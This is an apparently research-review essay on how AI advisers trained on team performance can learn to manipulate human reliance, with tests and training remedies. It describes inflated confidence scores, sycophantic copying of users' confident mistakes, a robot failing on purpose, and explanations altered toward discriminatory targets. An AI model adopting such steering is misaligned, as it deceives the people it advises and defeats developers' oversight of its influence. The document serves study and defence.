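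Researchers don't agree on these labels. Raees and Papangelis show that when a person drops their own wrong answer to follow an AI's correct advice, some researchers call this appropriate reliance and others call it "beneficial over-reliance".

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that counting outcomes this way can also mislead because it ignores how little the person could know when deciding. Someone who follows advice that is right 90% of the time has chosen well, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

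Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They compare this with the share for a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. A person who follows the AI more often than the rational decision-maker over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

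Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-choice questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 48 of the 60 routine questions but only 12 of the 40 unusual ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on routine questions and ignore it on unusual ones.

| The person follows the AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
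| On a random 60% of questions | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 |
| On every question | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| On routine questions only | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 76 |

The person who follows a random 60% of the advice has the appropriate level of reliance, because the rational decision-maker also follows 60%. Persuading this person to accept all the advice would add eight right answers, but it would also turn appropriate reliance into over-reliance. Judged in hindsight, even the best policy would have 12 cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, though nobody with the same information could do better.

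Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore measure the score that people lose as well as how much advice they follow. Let B be the person's score and R the rational decision-maker's. Let Rᵐ be the best possible score for someone who follows as much advice as the person does, and let Δ be the amount by which R beats the better of the AI alone and the person alone. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ.

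Reliance loss comes from following too much or too little advice, and discrimination loss comes from following the wrong pieces of it. In the example, Δ is 76 − 60 = 16. The person who follows advice at random has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 24/16 = 1.5. The person who accepts everything has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

Neither figure alone is enough to identify calibration. Persuasion removed the discrimination loss only because the person stopped choosing. Separately counting how often people follow right advice and wrong advice is more informative. Indiscriminate persuasion makes people follow more of both, while calibration in this example makes them follow more right advice and less wrong advice. This is probably the most useful test based on results, but it doesn't show how the system changed the person's mind.

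### One method with two targets

Li and Yin's experiments with altered explanations show why that omission matters. The researchers used a behaviour model to alter the scores showing which features of a case had counted towards an AI's recommendation. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic.

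Li and Yin trained a separate behaviour model for each task, using 15 decisions from each of 272 people.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI | People in the training data | Accuracy of the behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 74% |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Biased text | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Toxic text | 86% | 42 | 76% |

The method needs no access to the AI itself, so an outsider who could change what people see could also use it.

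Li and Yin tested the method on new people. Of these, 310 saw explanations with a discriminatory target, 276 saw explanations with a helpful target, and 603 saw ordinary explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The AI's recommendations did not depend on which explanations people saw.

The discriminatory target in the income task was "over $50,000" for every man and "under $50,000" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives and false negatives. Altered explanations widened the false-positive gap for income and reoffending (p < 0.05) and the false-negative gap for biased text (p < 0.01). The evidence for toxic text was weaker (p < 0.1).

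The helpful target made people more accurate at judging income, reoffending and biased text. It made no significant difference for toxic text, perhaps because people with ordinary explanations already got more than 80% right.

People rated the altered explanations much like the ordinary ones, and Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the survey asked people to rate the explanations but didn't ask whether anything about them seemed odd.

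Judged by results, the helpful version calibrated reliance and the discriminatory version manipulated it, but both used the same method. Li and Yin chose scores to lead people to a target decision, whether or not those scores showed how the AI had reached its answer. If the target was to reject the AI's recommendation, the scores had to lead the person away from it while still favouring it overall. Only the choice of target protected people from the discriminatory version, and they were never shown the target.

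### True messages and hidden influence

Requiring the system to tell the truth would rule out overly high confidence scores and many of Li and Yin's explanations. But true statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. Framing can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. An adviser could learn to pick whichever framing gets its advice accepted without ever having to say anything false.

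A truth test also has to allow for honest mistakes. A system that copies a person's mistake gives the same wrong answer as one that makes the mistake independently, so a developer can't tell from the answer alone which happened. The developer would have to compare that answer with the one the system gives when agreement earns no reward.

Another approach is to ask whether the influence depends on being hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Strudler proposes a similar condition, that the influence works only because the person doesn't know how it works. This suggests testing an AI adviser by telling people what it is doing and seeing whether it still has the same effect. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI adviser was overconfident,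 people accepted less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that some manipulation is open, while agreeing that defining it as hidden influence helps separate it from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. In one example, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a worker who wants to beat a recovering alcoholic to a promotion openly tempts them to drink. An AI companion that told users how hurt it would be if they ignored its advice would raise the same problem. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warn against tying the two too closely.

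### Reasons, and indifference to them

Guilt trips suggest that whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works. The traditional view is that persuasion gives people reasons while manipulation bypasses their reasoning. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal messages but little else. It would miss an inflated confidence score, which people think about consciously and may respond to sensibly. Defining manipulation as every influence other than rational argument covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

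Other philosophers argue that manipulation uses people's reasoning against them. Mills describes it as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Renzo describes it as deliberately interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. By Renzo's standard, a person who accepts correct advice because of a false confidence score has still been manipulated. The main difficulty is deciding which reasons count. A doctor's reasons for accepting an AI system's diagnosis might include only the patient's symptoms, or also the system's past accuracy.

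In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this carelessness, but found that the word wrongly suggested laziness, since many manipulators plan in detail. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls it indifference instead.

This account suits AI systems because it doesn't require malicious aims. A team score rewards false certainty as much as clear explanations if both improve the team's results equally, so it doesn't favour giving reasons for its own sake.

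But the same account seems too broad. If training selected a truthful and helpful explanation only because it improved decisions, the explanation would count as manipulation even if the person learned something from it. One reply is to judge the developer as well. A developer who restricts training to selecting among honest explanations has shown some concern for people's reasons, even though the score determines which explanation they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal, under which an algorithm can count as manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

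### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include, and explain the difficulties with each.

| Mark | When it is present | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's training score | The system may never act on it |
| Intent | People can understand the system as planning how the influence serves an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
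| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | People are always unaware of something about a system |
| Harm | The person would have been better off overall without the influence | Someone has to decide what counts as better off |

Leaving out intent would make a definition of manipulation too broad, because a system might do something harmful once by accident while trying out different actions. Covertness is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and people can change their beliefs for good reasons without being manipulated.

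Some researchers avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would make a tutor manipulative for choosing maths exercises that help students learn, even though influencing students is the tutor's purpose. The same objection applies to an adviser that helps people notice when its advice is weak.

### Where the tests disagree

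The next table applies the tests to five ways of changing which AI advice people follow. The entries on disclosure are predictions, except the one for inflated confidence, which Li and colleagues tested with people.

| Method | Better decisions? | True? | Works when disclosed? | Gives good reasons? | Marks present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating confidence | On average, if the AI is much more accurate than the person | No | Less well | No | Incentive, covertness, harm when the advice is wrong |
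| Replacing a manual with a summary | For people who choose reliably enough | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Incentive, intent |
| Doing easy tasks first | If the robot is also good at the hard ones | Yes | Probably | Partly | Incentive, intent |
| Failing on purpose | In simulation | Creates a false impression | Probably not | No | Incentive, intent, covertness |
| Agreeing with a confident mistake | In unsure cases only | No | Probably not | No | Incentive, covertness, harm if the person would have listened |

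Results and honesty are the criteria that conflict most. Inflated confidence scores can improve average accuracy even though they give people a false reason to accept advice. A summary containing only true statements can lead error-prone people to worse decisions than the full manual would. Judging only by results could therefore favour the inflated score over the true summary.

The summary isn't perfect by the other standards either. It leaves out how much better one setting is than the other, which is a real reason to take more or less care over the choice. But it doesn't depend on secrecy, because someone who knows that the assistant always shows a summary can still use it to find the better setting.

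Deliberate failure is harder to defend than doing easy tasks first, even where it improves the team's result, because it gives the person false evidence about the robot's skill. The robot's performance on easy tasks is real evidence, though it may be a poor guide to how it will do on hard ones. The person can see the order of the tasks but not the reason for it. Whether the ordering counts as covert depends on how much the robot ought to explain.

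A system that agrees with a person's confident mistakes looks more accurate than it is, so the person relies on it more when they feel unsure. That extra reliance looks like calibration to a developer who examines only those cases. A person who knew that the system copied their confident answers would stop treating its agreement as evidence.

Under Klenk's account, all five methods get the same verdict if training or planning selected them only for their effect on the score. The account is therefore more useful for judging an objective than for comparing the methods that objective produces.

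For AI advisers, disclosure is probably the best working test. In these five cases it broadly agrees with the test of giving good reasons, and a developer can try it in an experiment without first deciding what counts as a reason. Developers still need a separate check for open pressure, such as guilt trips. Disclosure can also give false alarms, because a warning may make people distrust a good summary, so a fall in reliance afterward is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation.

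### What good results leave out

Results also depend on which tasks the developer scores. In the earlier example of 100 cases, persuading a person to follow 90% of a system's advice instead of 50% raised the team's accuracy from 70% to 78%.

Suppose the person carries the same trust into unscored tasks, where the system is right only 40% of the time and the person is still right 60% of the time. The team's accuracy on those tasks falls from 50% to 42%. This loss cancels the gain on scored tasks if the person does equally many of each, and exceeds it if most of their tasks are unscored. The developer, who sees only the scored tasks, still records an eight-point improvement. Honest confidence scores would do less damage, because they would be lower on the tasks where the system is weak.

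A paternalist, who thinks it can be right to steer people for their own good, could reply that this is a reason to score more tasks. If a full count showed that people made better decisions by their own standards, the objection would disappear. Carroll and colleagues mention an example of apparently beneficial steering. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to stay with the default.

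This reply answers the problem of unscored tasks, at least in principle. It doesn't answer Renzo's argument that a paternalistic manipulator adopts the other person's goal but doesn't leave them free to decide how to pursue it. This matters especially when people make decisions with AI advice. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because of an inflated score is still accountable for a decision based on a figure that someone else falsified.

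The paternalist can still argue that manipulation is sometimes the lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to the friend's own decision to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified overall, but an honest way to help would still be better. By that reasoning, a developer should inflate confidence only if no honest method, such as telling people who overrate themselves how accurate they are, would work as well.

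A manipulative display isn't excused by the fact that every display influences people somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

Consent is a better defence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people could meaningfully ask a recommender to influence them to learn more maths. A doctor could similarly agree to let a hospital adjust how an AI displays its confidence. But the doctor would have to know enough for the agreement to be meaningful, and a doctor who knew the confidence scores were too high might discount them.

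### What the EU AI Act prohibits

European Union law has its own definition of prohibited manipulation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, notes that the ban in the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. These are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. According to the guidelines, the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

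1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that people would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

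The Commission's original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, which is hard to establish for a trained system. Franklin and colleagues connect it to whether the system plans how its behaviour serves an objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer intent from the designers' or users' aims, the product's purpose, or foreseeable effects.

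The Commission reads the ban more broadly, saying that a system can use prohibited techniques even if no human intended it to, for example because it learned to game human feedback during training. The same reasoning would cover a system that learned such techniques from a team score. But a system whose manipulative behaviour is incidental falls outside the ban as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

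The guidelines draw on several of the philosophical tests. They describe persuasion as open influence that gives people relevant and accurate information, and manipulation as mostly covert influence that often exploits psychological weaknesses. They also recognise that people may be aware of manipulation but unable to resist it. But a system that openly uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language is not manipulative if they have freely agreed to it.

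Inflated confidence would probably count as a deceptive technique, since it presents false information that changes people's decisions. Using it in an art quiz would cause no significant harm, but using it in a hospital might. The ban covers harm to patients as well as to the doctor using the system.

A system may also agree with a person who is confidently wrong. If the person would have made the same mistake without the system, the third condition doesn't hold for that decision. The ban could apply only if the agreement made the person less likely to catch the mistake or led them to follow harmful advice later.

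Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the penalties are so severe. It says the ban doesn't cover, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits to users' health outweigh their temporary discomfort. There, the same people bear the discomfort and get the benefit, so the example doesn't settle whether more accurate diagnoses for most patients could outweigh serious harm to the few whose doctors accepted a wrong answer that the AI gave confidently.

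## Whether the incentive can be removed, and at what cost

A legal ban can deter developers from releasing a manipulative system, but it doesn't change what training rewards. To change that, developers have to change the score or the way people use the advice. Two methods described earlier don't remove the incentive. Ratings given in hindsight are more accurate but still depend on which advice the person followed, and a reward for gaining the person's trust adds another reason to influence them.

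### Training for accuracy and calibration alone

The most direct remedy is to leave people out of the score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training method called RLCR, in which a language model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, it earns on average

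p² − (q − p)².

The model scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An answer that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if labeled 60%, and 0.32 if labeled 80%. The score doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the advice, so the model can't raise its score by steering how much people rely on it.

This does little harm to standalone accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, on both familiar and new kinds of questions. Ordinary training for right answers made calibration worse, because it doesn't penalise confident guesses. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

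The team may lose more, since people in the test by Mahmood and colleagues did better with a model that focused on the cases where they were unsure. But a developer could keep that gain without bringing back the incentive, because the model's training also gave it no credit for influencing people.

Someone still has to decide how to show the AI's confidence. The developer could publish a fixed rule, such as always giving the percentage next to the advice, and let people decide how to use it. If the developer instead picks whichever display gives the best team results, the incentive to steer how much people rely on the AI returns in the design of the interface. A developer could still choose a published rule for its effect on team results, but publishing it lets users and auditors see the choice.

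### Adding a constraint to the team score

A developer could keep the team score but require the system's confidence to be calibrated. Each confidence label would then be accurate on average, but the system could still steer people by choosing which advice to group under the same label.

In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a sender who picks predictions to influence what people do. The predictions must be right on average across the cases where they lead a person to the same action. This protects people to some extent, because they can't do better by always swapping one action for another. But Tang and colleagues point out that a system could meet this requirement by predicting the overall average every time.

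Suppose half of a system's advice is right 90% of the time and half is right 60% of the time. The person is right 80% of the time but believes they never err, so they accept only advice labelled 75% or higher. If the system labels the two halves 90% and 60%, the person accepts the better half and solves the remaining problems themselves, and the team averages 0.45. If the system labels everything 75%, it is still perfectly calibrated, but the person accepts all the advice and the team averages 0.50. For a person who really never errs, the same change would lower the team's average from 0.65 to 0.50.

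Calibration doesn't prevent copied mistakes either. In the earlier example, a system that copied people's confident answers was right in 80% of those cases. If it reported 80% confidence in those answers, it would pass a calibration check, even though it could have given the right answer every time.

In practice, a developer would have to allow some calibration error. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a system would use that allowance when its payoff depends only on how people respond, as with an acceptance score. The system does best by being overconfident when the true probability is high, underconfident when it is low, and accurate in between. Even a small allowance can matter near a threshold. The advice in the confidence-inflation experiment had an average error of 0.074, and an allowance that large would let a system relabel all its 70% advice as 75%.

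Subtracting a Brier penalty from the team score has a similar weakness. Relabelling 70% advice as 75% adds only 0.0025 to the penalty but raises the team's result from 0.1 to 0.4 for the person who overrates themselves. The penalty would need a weight of at least 120 for the accurate 70% label to score as well. A strict rule against overstatement would prevent this, but the team would lose the 0.3 gain unless the person learned their real accuracy some other way.

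### Ignoring effects that run through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes scoring an action as if it had no effect on some sensitive part of the world, which the paper calls "delicate". For an adviser, this could be the person's trust. The developer estimates how trust would have developed under a default adviser, then trains the system on a score that uses this estimate instead of the trust the system actually produced. The estimate must not depend on what the system does. It can come from simulating the default adviser, from a rule about how trust usually drifts, or from assuming that trust stays at its starting level.

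The paper illustrates the lost reward with a robot fetching an ice cream. A long route earns a reward of 1, and a short route earns 10 but has a person standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and earns 10. A robot trained as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this robot takes the short route, so it still responds to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

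The drawbacks were much smaller in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Scoring each recommender as if it had not changed users' interests slowed the change in those interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Krueger and colleagues had instead moved recommenders between groups of users. That reduced the change at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually changed users' interests more.

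Removing the incentive from advisers may also lower team performance only slightly. In the dog-and-object experiment by Amin and colleagues, leaving out the credit for winning trust lowered simulated teams' performance by about 0.9 percentage points.

An AI can still influence people after the incentive to do so is removed. In the recommender simulation, even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat, because users came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if such side effects are harmless, a condition the paper calls stability and says is hard to prove. The method also requires knowing what would have happened to the person under different advice. Experiments can't establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions, so the developer has to rely on a model of how trust changes.

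The effect also depends on what the developer holds fixed. Fixing trust removes the reward for changing the person over time, but a system can still exploit how people already react to a high confidence score. Fixing reliance would remove the reward for that too, but the stated confidence would then no longer affect the team's score, so training wouldn't reward making it accurate. The developer could add the Brier score to reward accurate confidence, but that would be close to training for accuracy and calibration alone.

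### Rewarding a listener's correct judgments

Other methods keep reliance in the score but reward it only when it is appropriate. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained language models on how a simulated listener judged their answers. A model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and the listener, another language model, accepted or rejected each response. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response so that the listener would judge how sure the writing sounded.

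Training favoured accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one equally. It favoured rejecting a right answer less and accepting a wrong one least.

Five people recruited online played what was presented as a trivia game with a teammate, whose answers came from a model before or after this training. Excluding questions whose answers they already knew, they accepted 32 wrong answers and 31 right ones from the original model, and 17 wrong answers and 30 right ones from the trained model. If the training had simply made the model more persuasive, people would have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so this looks like calibration, though five people is a very small sample.

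However, the same model declined to answer 25% of questions in automatic tests, up from about 1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that the researchers had not used in training, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training for right answers alone gave scores of 0.39 for truthfulness and 0.97 for informativeness.

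This reward still gives the system an incentive to shape how much people rely on it. When an answer is right, the system is rewarded for anything that makes the listener accept it, including an authoritative tone or an invented detail. The trained model justified one right answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh", and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find this manner off-putting.

A reward based on a yes-or-no choice also favours pushing people towards acceptance or rejection. Suppose the four outcomes were worth 1, 1, 0 and −1 in the order above. Acceptance would then earn more on average than rejection whenever the advice was more than two-thirds likely to be right. The system would do best by sounding sure enough for people to accept advice that was 70% likely to be right, and unsure enough for them to reject advice that was 60% likely to be right.

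*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this incentive by rewarding a language model for the accuracy of its reader's forecast. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. If a claim is right 70% of the time, leading the reader to give it a 70% probability yields an average reward of −0.61, while leading them to 90% yields −0.76.

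The researchers first taught the model to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs from it on the same topic, had another model summarise them with confidence based on how often each claim appeared, and trained the first model on the summaries. They then trained it on the reader's forecasts. With both simulated and human readers, the resulting model was much better calibrated than one trained to be factual, and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The model's claims were also better calibrated when it wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

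One drawback may be less precise answers. Band and colleagues think their models were more accurate on biographies partly because the models made more claims that were vague but correct. The evidence on reliance is also limited because the researchers asked readers to ignore their prior knowledge, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages.

The reward favors text that leaves readers with accurate beliefs, even when the text itself is inaccurate. If readers subtract ten points from every percentage they see, the system scores best by writing 80% when the true figure is 70%. That would mislead a new reader who took the figure literally. Requiring literal calibration as well would protect that reader but would leave the others too doubtful.

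Training with several listeners might make it harder for a model to exploit any one listener's habits. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses several listeners for a different purpose. It scores a model's reasoning by how well other models can continue from part of it, and uses a separate round of training to recover accuracy.

### Showing agreement where people feel sure

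Amin and colleagues train two models to address the conflict between agreeing with people and correcting them. One learns to predict people's own answers, with more weight on cases where people feel confident. The other learns to predict the right answers, with more weight on cases where people feel unsure. For each new case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so people don't have to report how confident they feel.

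With simulated people, this raised team accuracy to 75.13%, about four points above the best single model. Choosing between the two models using people's estimated confidence gave 74.75%, only 0.38 points lower.

This design builds in the incentive. The agreeing model is trained to match the person's answer, right or wrong, and the reliance formula rewards that agreement with more reliance on the other model. The design does remove the need for one model to give up accuracy when people are unsure in order to agree with them when they are confident.

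The figures don't show how much of the gain came from copying people. On its own, the combined system was right 82.64% of the time, against 69.87% for the standard model, so having two specialised models may explain much of the gain. A fairer comparison would replace the agreeing model with one trained on the right answers to the same cases. In a separate simulation of college admissions, people were always right when confident under the default settings, so there were no mistakes to copy. Amin and colleagues also prove a minimum gain under simplifying assumptions, but this minimum shrinks to zero as people's accuracy in confident cases falls to 50%.

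An honest alternative would be for the AI to give no advice where people feel sure and are usually right. Under the reliance formula, this should preserve trust as well as copying their answer does, because it never contradicts them, and it avoids presenting a copied answer as independent support. But real people might react differently to getting no advice, and the team would lose any chance to correct confident mistakes.

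### Showing people how often they are likely to be right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tested a version of this alternative, along with a more open one. Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers estimated each participant's chance of being right on a new case in four steps:

1. They collected the participant's predictions on a small number of cases.
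2. They fitted simple decision rules to those predictions.
3. The participant corrected the rules to match their own thinking.
4. The researchers applied the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculated how often they were right.

In the main experiment, 293 people completed the task under one of five conditions. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| What people saw | Their accuracy |
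|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's advice and confidence | 72.0% |
| The advice and both chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The advice only after answering, if they were more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| No specific advice, if they were more likely to be right | 75.4% |

Showing the AI's confidence alone did not help, which is a reason for caution about any plan that relies on calibrated scores. The other three designs made people agree less with wrong advice and did not clearly change how often they agreed with right advice. Only the design that changed the timing of the advice led to significantly more accurate decisions than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The evidence for the other two was weaker (p = 0.078 for each).

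Displaying both chances lets people see how they are being influenced, while the other two designs steer them without showing the comparison. The open design was within about a point of the better hidden one, so hiding the influence may gain little. But the open design relies on people believing the estimate. About a quarter of those who saw it doubted that the system could judge their ability, and another quarter ignored it.

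These designs don't remove the incentive from the AI's training, but they can make exaggeration less useful. In the earlier example, a person who knows they are right 80% of the time doesn't need an inflated label to accept 70% advice. But the estimate of the person's accuracy has to be made independently of the team score. If training could adjust that estimate, understating people's accuracy would increase reliance as effectively as overstating the AI's confidence.

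### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) changes what the person earns. In the accept-or-solve model, people accept some advice that is less accurate than they are because solving the problem themselves takes effort. This effect disappears if they receive a bonus of λ/a for each right answer they reach alone, where λ is the cost of effort and a is the person's accuracy.

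The researchers tested bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. A third earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another third earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The rest earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves and the AI had low confidence on it.

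| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Advice accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus helped most where people had an advantage, but the overall gain was only one point. A difference that small between groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance, so its reported significance (p < 0.001) probably depends on how the analysis weighted participants. People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer pictures. Multiplying accuracy by pictures finished suggests they got about 15 right, compared with about 16 for people with no bonus.

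Some people chose to solve a picture themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 45% with the bonus on every picture, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some of these people may have thought about the picture and agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money. The fall in measured reliance therefore overstates how much more people thought for themselves.

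A bonus can also give the AI a new reason to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a person never errs, and the effort of solving a case subtracts 0.5 from the score. A bonus of 0.5 then raises their threshold for accepting advice from 75% to 100%. They now solve cases themselves where the advice is right 80% of the time, and the team scores 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would get if they accepted. If the team score excludes the bonus, a system could recover the lost 0.1 by labelling that advice 100%. The bonus makes sense when accuracy or practice matters more than effort, but then the team score should reflect that too.

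### Tests that would expose steering

To check whether a remedy worked, a developer needs to compare the team-trained system with a baseline. The natural choice is a version of the same model trained only for accuracy and calibration, with people randomly assigned to use one or the other.

One test, described earlier for chatbots, is to plant wrong answers and count how often people accept them, separately from how often they accept right ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers accepted, the developer would need about 390 independent decisions per version. The developer should also include the system's own mistakes, because a planted answer doesn't show how sure the system sounds when it is wrong.

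A test could show what people learned by having them work alone, then with one of the two systems, then alone again on new cases. Good explanations should leave them at least as accurate as before, while hints would help only while they were available. A system that made people overconfident could leave them worse at knowing when to seek help, even if their accuracy stayed the same. Stengel-Eskin et al., Band et al., Ma et al. and Holstein et al. didn't include this test in their experiments.

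Testing people on unscored tasks would show whether they trust a system more than they should. The tests on new kinds of questions described above measured whether a model's confidence stayed accurate, but they didn't follow the same people from one task to another. A stronger test would move people, without warning, from a task where the system is better than they are to one where it is worse. If the system's confidence scores are accurate, reliance should fall quickly. If reliance stays high, the gain on the scored task may come with worse results on other tasks.

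In a disclosure test, the developer would tell some users of the team-trained system what it had learned to do, such as agreeing with them when they feel sure. Users of the comparison system should get an equally detailed description of how theirs works, because any warning can cause distrust. If disclosure removes much more of the benefit for the team-trained system, that benefit probably depended on people not knowing how the system influenced them.
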